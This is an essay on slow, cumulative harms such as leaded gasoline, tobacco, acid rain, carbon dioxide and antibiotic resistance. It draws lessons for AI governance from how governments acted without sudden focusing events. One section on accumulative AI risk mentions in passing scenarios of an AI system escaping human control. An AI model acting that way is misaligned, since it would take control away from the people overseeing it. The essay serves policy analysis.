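# Lessons for AI governance from slow, cumulative harms: tobacco, lead, ozone, climate change and antibiotic resistance

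## What a creeping risk is

A creeping risk is a harm that builds up gradually, spreads over many people or places, and has no clear starting point or single triggering event. The best-known cases are cigarettes, leaded gasoline, acid rain, ozone depletion, climate change and antibiotic resistance. Governments eventually acted on all of them, but at very different speeds and with tools as different as lawsuits, treaties, numerical targets and voluntary pledges by industry.

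The most familiar difference between creeping harms and an earthquake or an oil spill is the long lag between cause and harm. Lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette. Deaths in a given year therefore reflect how people smoked a generation earlier, and they can keep rising after sales begin to fall.

Damage also accumulates. The Aral Sea in Central Asia began to shrink in the early 1960s, when Soviet leaders diverted more and more of its two feeder rivers to irrigate cotton. By the mid-1990s its level had fallen by about 15 metres and its surface had shrunk by half, and it kept shrinking after that. Glantz generalizes from this case in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, arguing that such a problem is hardly worse today than it was yesterday, and that tomorrow will look much like today. People therefore have no new reason on any particular day to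 behave differently.

A creeping risk also has many contributors. A doctor who prescribes one unnecessary course of antibiotics adds almost nothing to antimicrobial resistance, the evolved ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them, but millions of doctors, patients and farmers together add a great deal. *Tyranny of small decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes this pattern in environmental policy, where a series of small choices produces a large outcome that nobody chose.

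Nobody can identify the victims of a creeping risk in advance and, unlike with a mine collapse, often nobody can identify them afterwards either. Lead from car exhaust lowered children's test scores by a few points on average across whole populations, but no parent could tell what it had done to their own child.

Finally, a creeping risk has no clear threshold. Climate scientists long used a doubling of pre-industrial carbon dioxide as a benchmark, but Glantz points out that the choice was arbitrary, since nothing special happens in the atmosphere at that level. Real thresholds may exist, beyond which damage becomes hard to undo, but people often recognize them only after crossing them. For example, when people cut shrimp ponds into a mangrove forest one at a time, nobody can say which pond turns a change in land use into the destruction of the forest.

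These traits are matters of degree, and researchers classify the cases differently. Glantz counts acid rain and ozone depletion as creeping problems. The Environmental Law Institute's *Blindsided by Change* lists both among threats that "emerged fairly rapidly" and classifies as slow only problems such as climate change, species extinction and soil erosion. The classification depends partly on whether one times the buildup of the pollutants, which took decades, or public awareness of the damage, which came much faster.

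### The threat and the attention it gets

A threat can grow faster or slower than public alarm about it. This is the central idea of *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), a study of "creeping crises". The study combines two older definitions of a crisis. In the objective definition, a crisis is a real danger that develops from root causes through an incubation period to an acute phase, whatever anyone thinks about it. In the subjective definition, a crisis exists only when people share a sense that something they value is in urgent danger. Boin and colleagues define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, is foreshadowed by smaller "precursor events", attracts varying amounts of attention, and receives an inadequate response from the authorities.

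The two remaining variables, development and attention, can each rise, stall or fall independently. AIDS is one of their examples. Americans were dying of the disease for years while politicians hardly spoke of it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985. His death greatly increased attention to the epidemic without changing its course.

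*Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) further divides attention into that of experts, the media and politicians. Experts tend to be well informed long before the others act. In the meantime, officials can usually manage a precursor event, such as a forest fire or a hospital outbreak of a resistant infection, but their success can reduce attention while the underlying cause continues. Responsibility is also unclear, because a creeping crisis is neither a risk that everyone recognises, which regulators would handle, nor a declared emergency, which emergency managers would handle.

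Sometimes a society recognizes a danger but chooses to tolerate it because too many people depend on its cause. Boin and colleagues give cheap antibiotics and carbon-emitting vehicles as examples. Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen caused small earthquakes for years, and the state, which earned a great deal from the gas, was slow to recognize the problem.

The framework is more useful for raising questions than for answering them, and Boin and colleagues call their definition a working one. Because the definition includes an inadequate response, a slow threat that a government handles well doesn't count as a creeping crisis, so a collection of creeping crises cannot show how often governments succeed. The term "creeping risk" applies whatever the response, so it is better for comparing cases that went well with cases that went badly. Early action is not always right, either.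 Boin and colleagues warn that some growing problems fade on their own, and that drastic measures against an uncertain threat can make a government lose legitimacy.

### Why everyone has a reason to wait

Prevention costs money now and brings benefits later, often after the politician who voted for it has left office. Economists account for people's preference for the present with a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, although it estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

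*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports national surveys, including one of 2,932 American adults, in which large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even when it meant trade-offs, and preferred it to relief. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures. One possible reason voters still don't reward prevention at elections, the paper suggests, is that they seldom hear about prevention spending, whereas relief arrives while the disaster is in the news. The paper also cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

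This is good evidence against the idea that voters are incurably short-sighted, but it applies only partly to creeping risks, because Gilens and colleagues define a disaster as a discrete event and set climate policy apart as unusually polarized. How voters respond to a harm without a discrete event is still an open question.

A different obstacle is free riding, enjoying the benefit of a common effort without contributing to it. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, summarizes the theory he first set out in 1965. Suppose that clean air is worth B in total to N identical people, and that one of them could secure it for everybody at a cost of c. That person would receive only B/N, so acting alone is worthwhile only if B/N is greater than c. If B is a hundred times c, each member of a group of ten would gain ten times the cost and might well act alone. In a group of a thousand, each would gain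 a tenth of the cost, so a self-interested member would do nothing.

Group size also affects whether members can bargain with each other. Two firms can strike a bargain because each notices what the other does. In a group of a million, one person's failure to contribute has no visible effect, so there is nothing to bargain over. Olson argues that large groups organize only when they can reward or punish members individually, as a trade union does when it makes membership a condition of employment. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly have no way to do this.

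The same arithmetic explains why a small group that would lose heavily from a policy tends to prevail over a large group whose members would each gain a little. A few companies facing a ban on their product have a strong reason to pay for lobbyists, while each of the many people who would benefit has little reason to. With a creeping risk, many of those people do not know they would benefit, and some are not yet born.

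Researchers disagree about whether free riding is the main obstacle to climate action. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for the free-riding model weak compared with its influence. They see instead a conflict over distribution between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose. If countries hold back because they expect others to act, the remedy is a treaty that exposes and penalizes cheating. But if coal companies and their allies block action at home, a better treaty helps little until somebody compensates or outvotes them.

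People who can afford it may also protect themselves privately from a shared harm, for example by adapting locally to a warmer climate. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, 2026) adds this option to the usual choice between contributing to a collective solution and free riding. People who have bought their own protection have less reason to contribute to protection for everyone.

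### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) outlines his theory, in which three streams run at the same time and largely independently: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have ready, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. A chance for change opens when the streams come together. Statistics alone often fail to bring them together, and Kingdon thought a problem usually needs a push, such as a focusing event.

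Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) in *During Disaster*, he defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The 1989 wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska meets all these criteria. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

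A creeping risk meets hardly any of these conditions, so it gets less publicity, and officials also lose an excuse. DeLeo and colleagues note that suddenness helps officials because they can say that nobody could have foreseen the event, which shifts the blame to chance. Officials who declare a slow harm urgent invite the question of why they did nothing for twenty years.

News coverage adds to the difficulty. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied how media in one country cover natural disasters in another. The published version of their study includes more than 2,600 disasters since 2016, according to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026). An earthquake raised the volume of articles by 7.4%, according to the University of Warwick, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures produced no systematic rise. Coverage climbed sharply once a disaster had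 killed about 20 people. The study looked only at foreign coverage, and a drought may well lead the news at home, but a global problem needs foreign attention. Speed seems to matter for social and economic changes too. David Rejeski of the Wilson Center estimates that changes below about 2 to 3 percent a year tend to escape political notice.

A focusing event is neither sufficient nor necessary for policymakers to act on a problem. School shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events rarely made reform possible, while experience with repeated ones did. Some slow problems reach the agenda through indicators, the running counts and measurements that show a problem getting worse. The H5N1 strain of avian influenza never infected more than 120 people a year, yet in DeLeo and colleagues' statistical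 analysis its case counts were associated with significantly more discussion in the US Congress. The prospect of a pandemic led policymakers to revisit emergency organization and the liability rules for vaccines.

COVID-19 was not sudden in Birkland's sense, it was global, and officials knew of it before the public did, but it still dominated politics because the numbers rose so fast. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. They also found that the eleven laws Congress passed in response by the third quarter of 2020 dealt with relief and treatment, and that none tried to prevent the next pandemic. The avian influenza case is more hopeful for creeping risks, although officials in that case could picture a sudden catastrophe at the end of the slow trend.

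### Accumulation that reverses and accumulation that lasts

The harm done by waiting depends on what happens once people stop adding to the problem. If S is the amount of a pollutant in the air, E is yearly emissions and T is the average number of years that a unit stays there, then S changes by E − S/T each year and, with steady emissions, settles at E × T. For sulfur dioxide, a main cause of acid deposition (acid rain plus acid gases and particles that settle dry), T is a matter of days. The amount in the air therefore follows current emissions closely, and deposition drops soon after power stations cut them. Lakes and soils can then start to recover, but this takes years to decades because acid has washed out minerals that weathering rock replaces slowly.

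Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime in the air. Plants and the ocean absorb part of what people emit within decades, but a substantial share stays in the air for thousands of years, so the amount there behaves much like a running total of past emissions. Cutting emissions slows warming and ending them roughly stops it, but temperatures then stay near their peak for centuries unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air.

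Antibiotic resistance falls somewhere in between. Resistance often slows a microbe's growth, and where it does, resistant strains can become less common after doctors prescribe less of the drug. Some resistance genes persist anyway, which may be because they slow growth very little or because they sit on the same piece of DNA as resistance to another drug still in wide use. Resistance genes also replicate, which no pollutant does, so the stock can grow without new contributions.

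Delaying action on acid rain damages more lakes for as long as the delay lasts, but a delay over carbon dioxide, or over a resistance gene that has already spread, leaves people who had no part in the decision to live with the consequences. Glantz observes that people tend to regard small early changes as easily reversible. They are right about some creeping risks, but "wait and see" sounds equally sensible for those that are hard to reverse.

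### Why people ask this about AI

Accumulative AI risk is the possibility that many smaller AI-related harms add up to a severe one without a single decisive event. Many discussions of AI's dangers focus instead on such an event, such as a system escaping human control or an attack that a system made possible, after which governments would finally act. Earlier research on creeping crises came close to the idea of accumulative risk. In 2020 Boin and colleagues listed the build-up of personal data in the hands of companies and governments as a creeping crisis, with the hacking of AI controls in cars as one of its episodes. In their 2021 book, Swapnil Vashishtha and Mark Rhinard found that vested interests and dependence on the technology hindered costly intervention. If AI's harms do accumulate this way, governments cannot count on a focusing event to prompt action, and the older cases are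 the best available evidence on what makes governments act without one. The obvious doubt is whether lessons from those cases apply at AI's pace, since lead and carbon dioxide built up over decades and AI systems change within months.

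## 1921 to 1964: leaded gasoline, cigarettes and manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt occurs when an interested party deliberately makes settled or strengthening evidence look uncertain. Creeping risks are especially easy to cast doubt on because the harm appears long after its cause and critics have no single victim to point to. The standard example is the tobacco companies of the 1950s, but the makers of leaded gasoline faced a similar threat thirty years earlier, when the evidence against their product was much thinner, and they kept selling it for another half century.

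### The 1925 hearing on leaded gasoline

On 9 December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio added tetraethyl lead to a test engine's fuel, and the engine ran more quietly and powerfully (*A century of tragedy*, The Conversation, 2021). Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) shows that the official responsible for such research advised against a study, partly because it might take a year, and preferred to rely on industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had collected experimental data, though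 he still expected the average street to be free of detectable lead.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. In 1924 Ethyl, the new company that marketed the additive, obtained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. That October, of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the bureau released its findings, which cleared leaded exhaust. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned sales anyway.

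The deaths were a focusing event, and they led the Surgeon General to call a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. But they drew attention to acute poisoning in factories, while the slow, cumulative risk came from exhaust. The companies could promise to make the factories safe. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) argues that the companies needed to keep the two dangers separate, because only the danger from exhaust could lead to a ban on sales.

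At the conference, Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would conserve petroleum. Executives also claimed that they had no alternative, which was false according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. A month earlier, he had predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on lead poisoning, pointed out that inspectors might control a factory but hardly a whole country.

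Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, made the argument that prevailed. He promised that the company would stop distribution at once if anyone showed an actual hazard from the exhaust. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". Alan Loeb, whose research Nriagu draws on, calls the principle that harm must be shown before regulation the Kehoe rule.

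The rule placed the burden of proof on the critics. Loeb explains that this suited Ethyl either way, because its sales would have been justified if leaded exhaust was harmless, and if it was harmful, the company could keep selling the product for the many years that proof would take, while the public carried the risk. The promise to stop also had no legal force. The Surgeon General had opened the conference by noting that no federal law allowed the Public Health Service to act even if it found the additive harmful. The debate over AI is again partly about who must prove what before a government acts.

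The conference asked for an expert committee, which had about seven months to do its work. Its researchers examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati: 134 drivers and garage workers who used or handled leaded gasoline, 57 who did the same jobs with unleaded fuel, and 61 factory workers exposed to lead dust. The drivers had used leaded gasoline for two years. A study like this could detect quick poisoning in adults, but not slow damage to children. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer and wider use might produce chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General.

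That research never happened. The Public Health Service left the follow-up to industry, as Kehoe had advised, and Kehoe ran it in a laboratory that the lead industry had built. Sales of leaded gasoline resumed in 1926. By the early 1970s, just before the phase-out began, American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

Historians disagree about how cynical all this was. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925. Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of the conference and present it as a victory for the critics, while Nriagu dates it to 5 May, before the conference, and calls it a public relations exercise. The evidence of harm from exhaust was thin, and most of the public health officials at the conference thought it unfair to ban a product without proof. But some of the reassurance was dishonest. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who secretly consulted for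 Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* vouching for the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline. The most damaging decision was probably to let industry collect all the later evidence, since under Kehoe's rule sales could be stopped only with evidence of harm.

### The case against cigarettes

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The rise was as fast in country districts as in cities with the best hospitals, which counted against some doctors' view that better diagnosis explained it. Car fumes, tarred roads and cigarettes had all spread over the same period, so nobody could tell from the trend alone which was responsible.

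Two large case-control studies appeared in 1950. In such studies, researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not, and ask both groups about their past. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that only 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of the same ages. About half of the cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19.1% of the other patients.

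In Britain, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients without cancer. Each cancer patient was matched with a patient of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital, and interviewers questioned both. The study defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 without it. The odds that a man had smoked were therefore 647 to 2 in the cancer group and 622 to 27 in the comparison group, a ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, this ratio roughly equals the factor by which smoking multiplies the risk. The estimate is imprecise because only two men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but heavy smoking was also more common in the cancer group. Among male smokers, 26.0% of the cancer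 patients had recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the others.

The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 of the patients they questioned had lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these 209 would have looked like heavy smokers too, but their recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease.

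Doll and Hill also considered whether cancer made people smoke, but ruled this out because the habit came first. They then considered whether something else caused both, but could think of no candidate. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in lung cancer, although patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, which didn't fit this conclusion.

The results of case-control studies also depend on the comparison group, and hospital patients may not smoke like the rest of the population. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, considered this weakness serious despite finding the evidence against smoking very strong. In a cohort study, researchers avoid this problem by recording the habits of a large group and then tracking who falls ill. Doll and Hill began one with British doctors in 1951, and 40,701 of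 them answered a questionnaire about their smoking, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

The American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. *The Case Against the Cigarette* gives lung cancer death rates of 12.8 per 100,000 a year for men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 for those who had. Former smokers had a lower rate than men who still smoked.

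### Cornfield's argument

None of these studies assigned people at random to smoke, so a hidden cause could have explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and more likely to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues argued in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk among smokers was too large for a hidden cause of this kind to explain.

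Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a share p of smokers and a share q of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers get lung cancer with probability a and everybody else with probability b. The observed ratio of risks is then:

(p × a + (1 − p) × b) / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

If the gene, and not smoking, causes the disease and only carriers get it, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk equals the ratio of the gene's frequency in the two groups. If non-carriers sometimes get the disease too, smokers and non-smokers share a background risk, which pulls the risk ratio closer to one. The risk ratio can therefore never be larger than the ratio of gene frequencies. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Since no more than 100% of smokers can carry it, at most about 11% of non-smokers can.

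Even a gene nine times as common among smokers could not explain their ninefold risk unless it was also extremely dangerous. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would have only 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. If the gene multiplied the risk by a hundred, they would have 8.3 times the risk, which is still less than nine. Nobody had found a gene or any other factor that came close to meeting these conditions.

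The argument does not rule out a hidden cause that explains part of the difference, and it weakens as the effect gets smaller. If smokers had 1.3 times the risk, a hidden cause would need to be only 1.3 times as common among them to explain it, and many traits differ by that much. The argument was therefore much weaker for researchers who later studied small effects of lead on children's test scores. Cornfield's reasoning is still used, and *The impossible confounder* applies a looser version of it to COVID-19 vaccines.

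### The industry's response

By 1959 the tobacco companies had been contesting the evidence for more than five years. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the campaign began. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers, and newspapers across the country covered the story.

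In December 1953 the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York with John W. Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill persuaded them that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said that authorities disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. They also accepted responsibility for people's health, said they put it above every other business consideration, and promised to pay for research.

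The money went through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with the geneticist C. C. Little as its scientific director. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research. Company files made public through lawsuits in the 1990s show that the industry's own researchers had already linked smoking to disease.

The committee paid for research into other causes of lung cancer. For example, it supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work established that asbestos causes the disease. Hueper's research was sound, but the companies could use it to suggest that cigarettes were only one of many possible causes.

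The companies also publicized independent studies that favoured them, and published their own research only when it did the same. To get its side on the air, the industry invoked the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule that until 1987 required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial topics.

Tobacco companies also asked for more proof, much as Kehoe had done in 1925. No single study can settle what causes a slow disease, so the request always sounded reasonable. In 1963 the *New York Times* still wrote in an editorial that the industry had a "valid point" and advised readers to wait for the Surgeon General's report, according to Visionlearning's *Comparison in practice*.

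These methods existed before tobacco companies used them. The sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to show how someone can mislead careful people without lying to them. In the model, a group of scientists compares two actions. They all know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for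 updating a probability on new evidence.

Policymakers in the model run no tests. They begin sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs as the scientists do. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without faking any, passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

If each scientist tries B ten times, about 26% of the studies will by chance show fewer than five successes, even though B is better. With 20 scientists, the propagandist has about five misleading studies to pass on each round. One study with four successes in ten lowers a policymaker's confidence that B is better from 25% to about 18%. If each scientist tried B a thousand times instead, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading.

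In many runs the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war in which the scientists' reports pull belief in B up and the propagandist's selection pulls it down. The propagandist does best when studies are small, B is only slightly better and each policymaker listens to few scientists. Adding scientists often made things worse, because the policymakers still listened to the same number while the propagandist had more flawed results to choose from.

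In a second version, the propagandist pays for studies and publishes only those with convenient results. The propagandist then does best by funding many tiny studies, because a few large ones would mostly favour B. Selective sharing is often the better strategy, because it costs little and the results come from independent scientists. A journalist who reports one study from each side every round also slows the policymakers' progress towards the truth, but does not stop it.

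The model has limits. Its policymakers never suspect that somebody is filtering what they hear, and the propagandist had less influence when the modellers stopped policymakers from counting the same study twice. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot establish what happened in the tobacco case, but they think it gives strong reason, together with the historical record, to believe the strategy caused much of the delay.

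The model fits tobacco less well than that suggests. In the model, a propagandist needs studies that point to the wrong conclusion, and few studies of smoking and lung cancer did. Of the 25 case-control studies that US government experts reviewed in 1964, 23 had found a statistically significant link. This may be why research into other causes of lung cancer was so useful to the companies. The model's conditions are small effects and ambiguous studies. They describe leaded gasoline better, but that industry hardly needed to filter other people's research because it paid for most of the research itself.

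### Sincere doubt and other reasons for delay

Some of the doubt about cigarettes was honest. Many doctors in the 1940s distrusted statistics as a way to find causes. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British smoking policy, says Ernest Kennaway's early work connecting cigarettes with lung cancer carried little weight for this reason. A 1950 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Cigarettes and cancer*, noted a different difficulty, that everyone is either a smoker or a non-smoker and each group may think the other prejudiced.

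Fisher is the hardest case to judge, because he was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers but had also taught for decades that only random assignment can rule out hidden causes. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he granted that the first studies made a good case for further investigation, but complained that researchers had mostly repeated the same kind of observation since. This was fair to many case-control studies but less fair to the cohort studies, which removed several possible biases. Fisher also never found a gene that satisfied Cornfield's conditions. A sincere sceptic was more useful to the companies than one who was merely hired, because they could quote him truthfully.

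Even without a campaign, governments would probably have moved slowly. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950 (Kinlen 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*), including many of the doctors and politicians who would have had to act. The British Treasury also got a substantial share of its revenue from tobacco duty. *Inhaling Democracy* describes how tobacco firms in West Germany persuaded the new government to treat their industry as an important part of economic and trade policy despite health concerns. American tobacco companies also gave money to politicians. Historians have no comparison country with the same smokers and taxes but no organized campaign to create doubt, so they cannot say how many years of delay to attribute to each cause.

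### The 1964 Surgeon General's report

The US Public Health Service had already published a review of smoking and lung cancer in 1959. As evidence accumulated, Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed a committee of ten scientists to review the effects of smoking on health as a whole. Terry let the tobacco industry object to candidates beforehand, which made it harder for the companies to call the committee's findings biased.

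The committee published its report, *Smoking and Health*, on 11 January 1964. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the 25 case-control studies gave a combined odds ratio of 5.4, and in the seven cohort studies smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. The committee set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. Those studies compared tobacco workers with the general population, which is less healthy on average than people with jobs, and the company had no record of which workers smoked.

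The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men, that their effect far outweighed every other factor, and that the more limited evidence for women pointed the same way. It called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not specify any.

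## 1958 to 1985: measurements that made slow change visible

Researchers who studied smoking could use death records that governments had kept for decades. No comparable records existed for carbon dioxide in the air, lead in the environment, acid in rain or ozone over Antarctica, so scientists had to build them. While a single study gives the level at one time, a long series also provides a baseline for measuring later change and lets scientists distinguish a trend from random variation, or noise.

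Suppose someone takes one reading a year for N years, and each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the estimated yearly trend is then:

σ × √(12 / (N³ − N))

Doubling the length of a long series therefore cuts the uncertainty in its trend almost threefold. More precise measurements also reduce the number of readings needed. Carbon dioxide rose by about 0.86 parts per million (ppm) a year in the 1960s. Estimating that trend with a standard error half the size of the trend takes 19 yearly readings if they scatter by 10 ppm, but only two if they scatter by 0.3 ppm.

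### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Carbon dioxide readings in the early 1950s varied by more than 10 ppm. Published values ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator, as Keeling recalls in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*. After a conference in 1954, Scandinavian institutions set up 15 measuring stations, but air passing over from a factory or a forest could change their results from day to day, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024). Most experts concluded that carbon dioxide levels really varied this much and that traditional chemical methods were accurate enough.

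Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist in California, distrusted these data. He collected air in glass flasks, froze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen and measured it with a mercury column. He kept getting about 315 ppm in air collected away from local sources. Each sample took over an hour to analyse, so he proposed using an infrared gas analyser for continuous measurements. This industrial device was expensive, and its manufacturer did not claim that it was accurate enough. In 1956 Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau interviewed Keeling for 15 minutes and decided to seek money for an analyser on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from cities and forests.

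Roger Revelle, who hired Keeling at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, preferred broad surveys that somebody could repeat 10 or 20 years later. He wanted Keeling to start with ships and aircraft, and held back his travel orders for Hawaii. Wexler finally sent someone else to install the analyser, which gave its first reading, 313 ppm, in March 1958.

The concentration then rose for two months and fell again, power failures interrupted the record, and Keeling feared that the numbers would be "hopelessly erratic". In the second year the pattern repeated almost exactly. Carbon dioxide peaked in May, fell while northern plants grew, and rose again in winter. This cycle was so regular that Keeling could roughly estimate the long-term rise after only two years. By early 1962 he could also show that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air, whereas the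 older, noisier data had suggested that nearly all of it did.

In *Keeling Curve Lessons*, the Scripps CO2 Program considers what would have happened if scientists had measured atmospheric CO2 only every decade or two. Critics could reasonably have asked whether the old and new readings were comparable, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation, but hardly anyone thinks to ask these questions about a continuous record.

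The record greatly influenced research. A presidential advisory panel endorsed continued monitoring in 1965, and by the early 1970s the curve had helped launch a research programme on carbon dioxide and climate. Its influence on emissions is much harder to find. Betts, Jones and colleagues report in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* that the yearly average at Mauna Loa reached 427.0 ppm in 2025, up 2.68 ppm from 2024. The average yearly rise in 2020–2025 was 2.61 ppm, three times the rate of the 1960s.

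### Lead in ice and in blood

Kehoe, whose laboratory dominated research on leaded gasoline, regarded the lead in ordinary people's bodies as natural. Nobody could test this without knowing how much lead there had been before industry.

In the 1950s, while using lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that lead from the surroundings kept getting into his samples. He built an ultra-clean laboratory and measured the tiny amounts that remained with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. The precautions were necessary. *Reliable Ultra Trace Analysis of Cd, U and Zn Concentrations in Greenland* reports that other researchers' figures for cadmium, zinc and mercury in Greenland ice, published in the 1970s, later proved too high by up to several orders of magnitude because the samples were contaminated.

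*Translating Analytical Techniques in Geochemistry to Environmental Health* recounts that by 1965 Patterson had found lead pollution in deep-ocean sediments and high-altitude snow. He and his colleagues then measured lead in successive layers of Greenland ice, which preserve a record from before anyone began monitoring. They reported in 1969 that lead had risen from less than 0.001 micrograms per kilogram in ice from about 800 BC to more than 0.2 in snow from 1965, with the steepest increase after 1940. People had therefore already raised the lead level that Kehoe took to be natural.

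This did not settle the political dispute over lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a review of airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences, but several panel members and contributors had ties to the oil and lead industries. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how the agency declined to rely on the resulting 1972 report, while the lead industry used it to argue that leaded gasoline was not a health concern.

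A national health survey conducted between 1976 and 1980 helped show what ice could not, which was how much of the lead in a child's blood came from cars rather than paint or food. The survey covered 27,801 Americans and included blood samples from 9,933 of them, according to the newsletter LEAD Action News. Over those years, the lead in gasoline fell by about 50% and average blood lead fell by 37%, according to the Cry Wolf Project's summary of the 1983 paper by Joseph Annest and colleagues.

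Americans' use of leaded gasoline and the lead in their blood also both peaked each summer, which made it less likely that the two had declined together by coincidence. Exposure to lead from paint and food stayed roughly constant through the year and had not dropped sharply, so neither source could explain the seasonal peaks or the overall decline.

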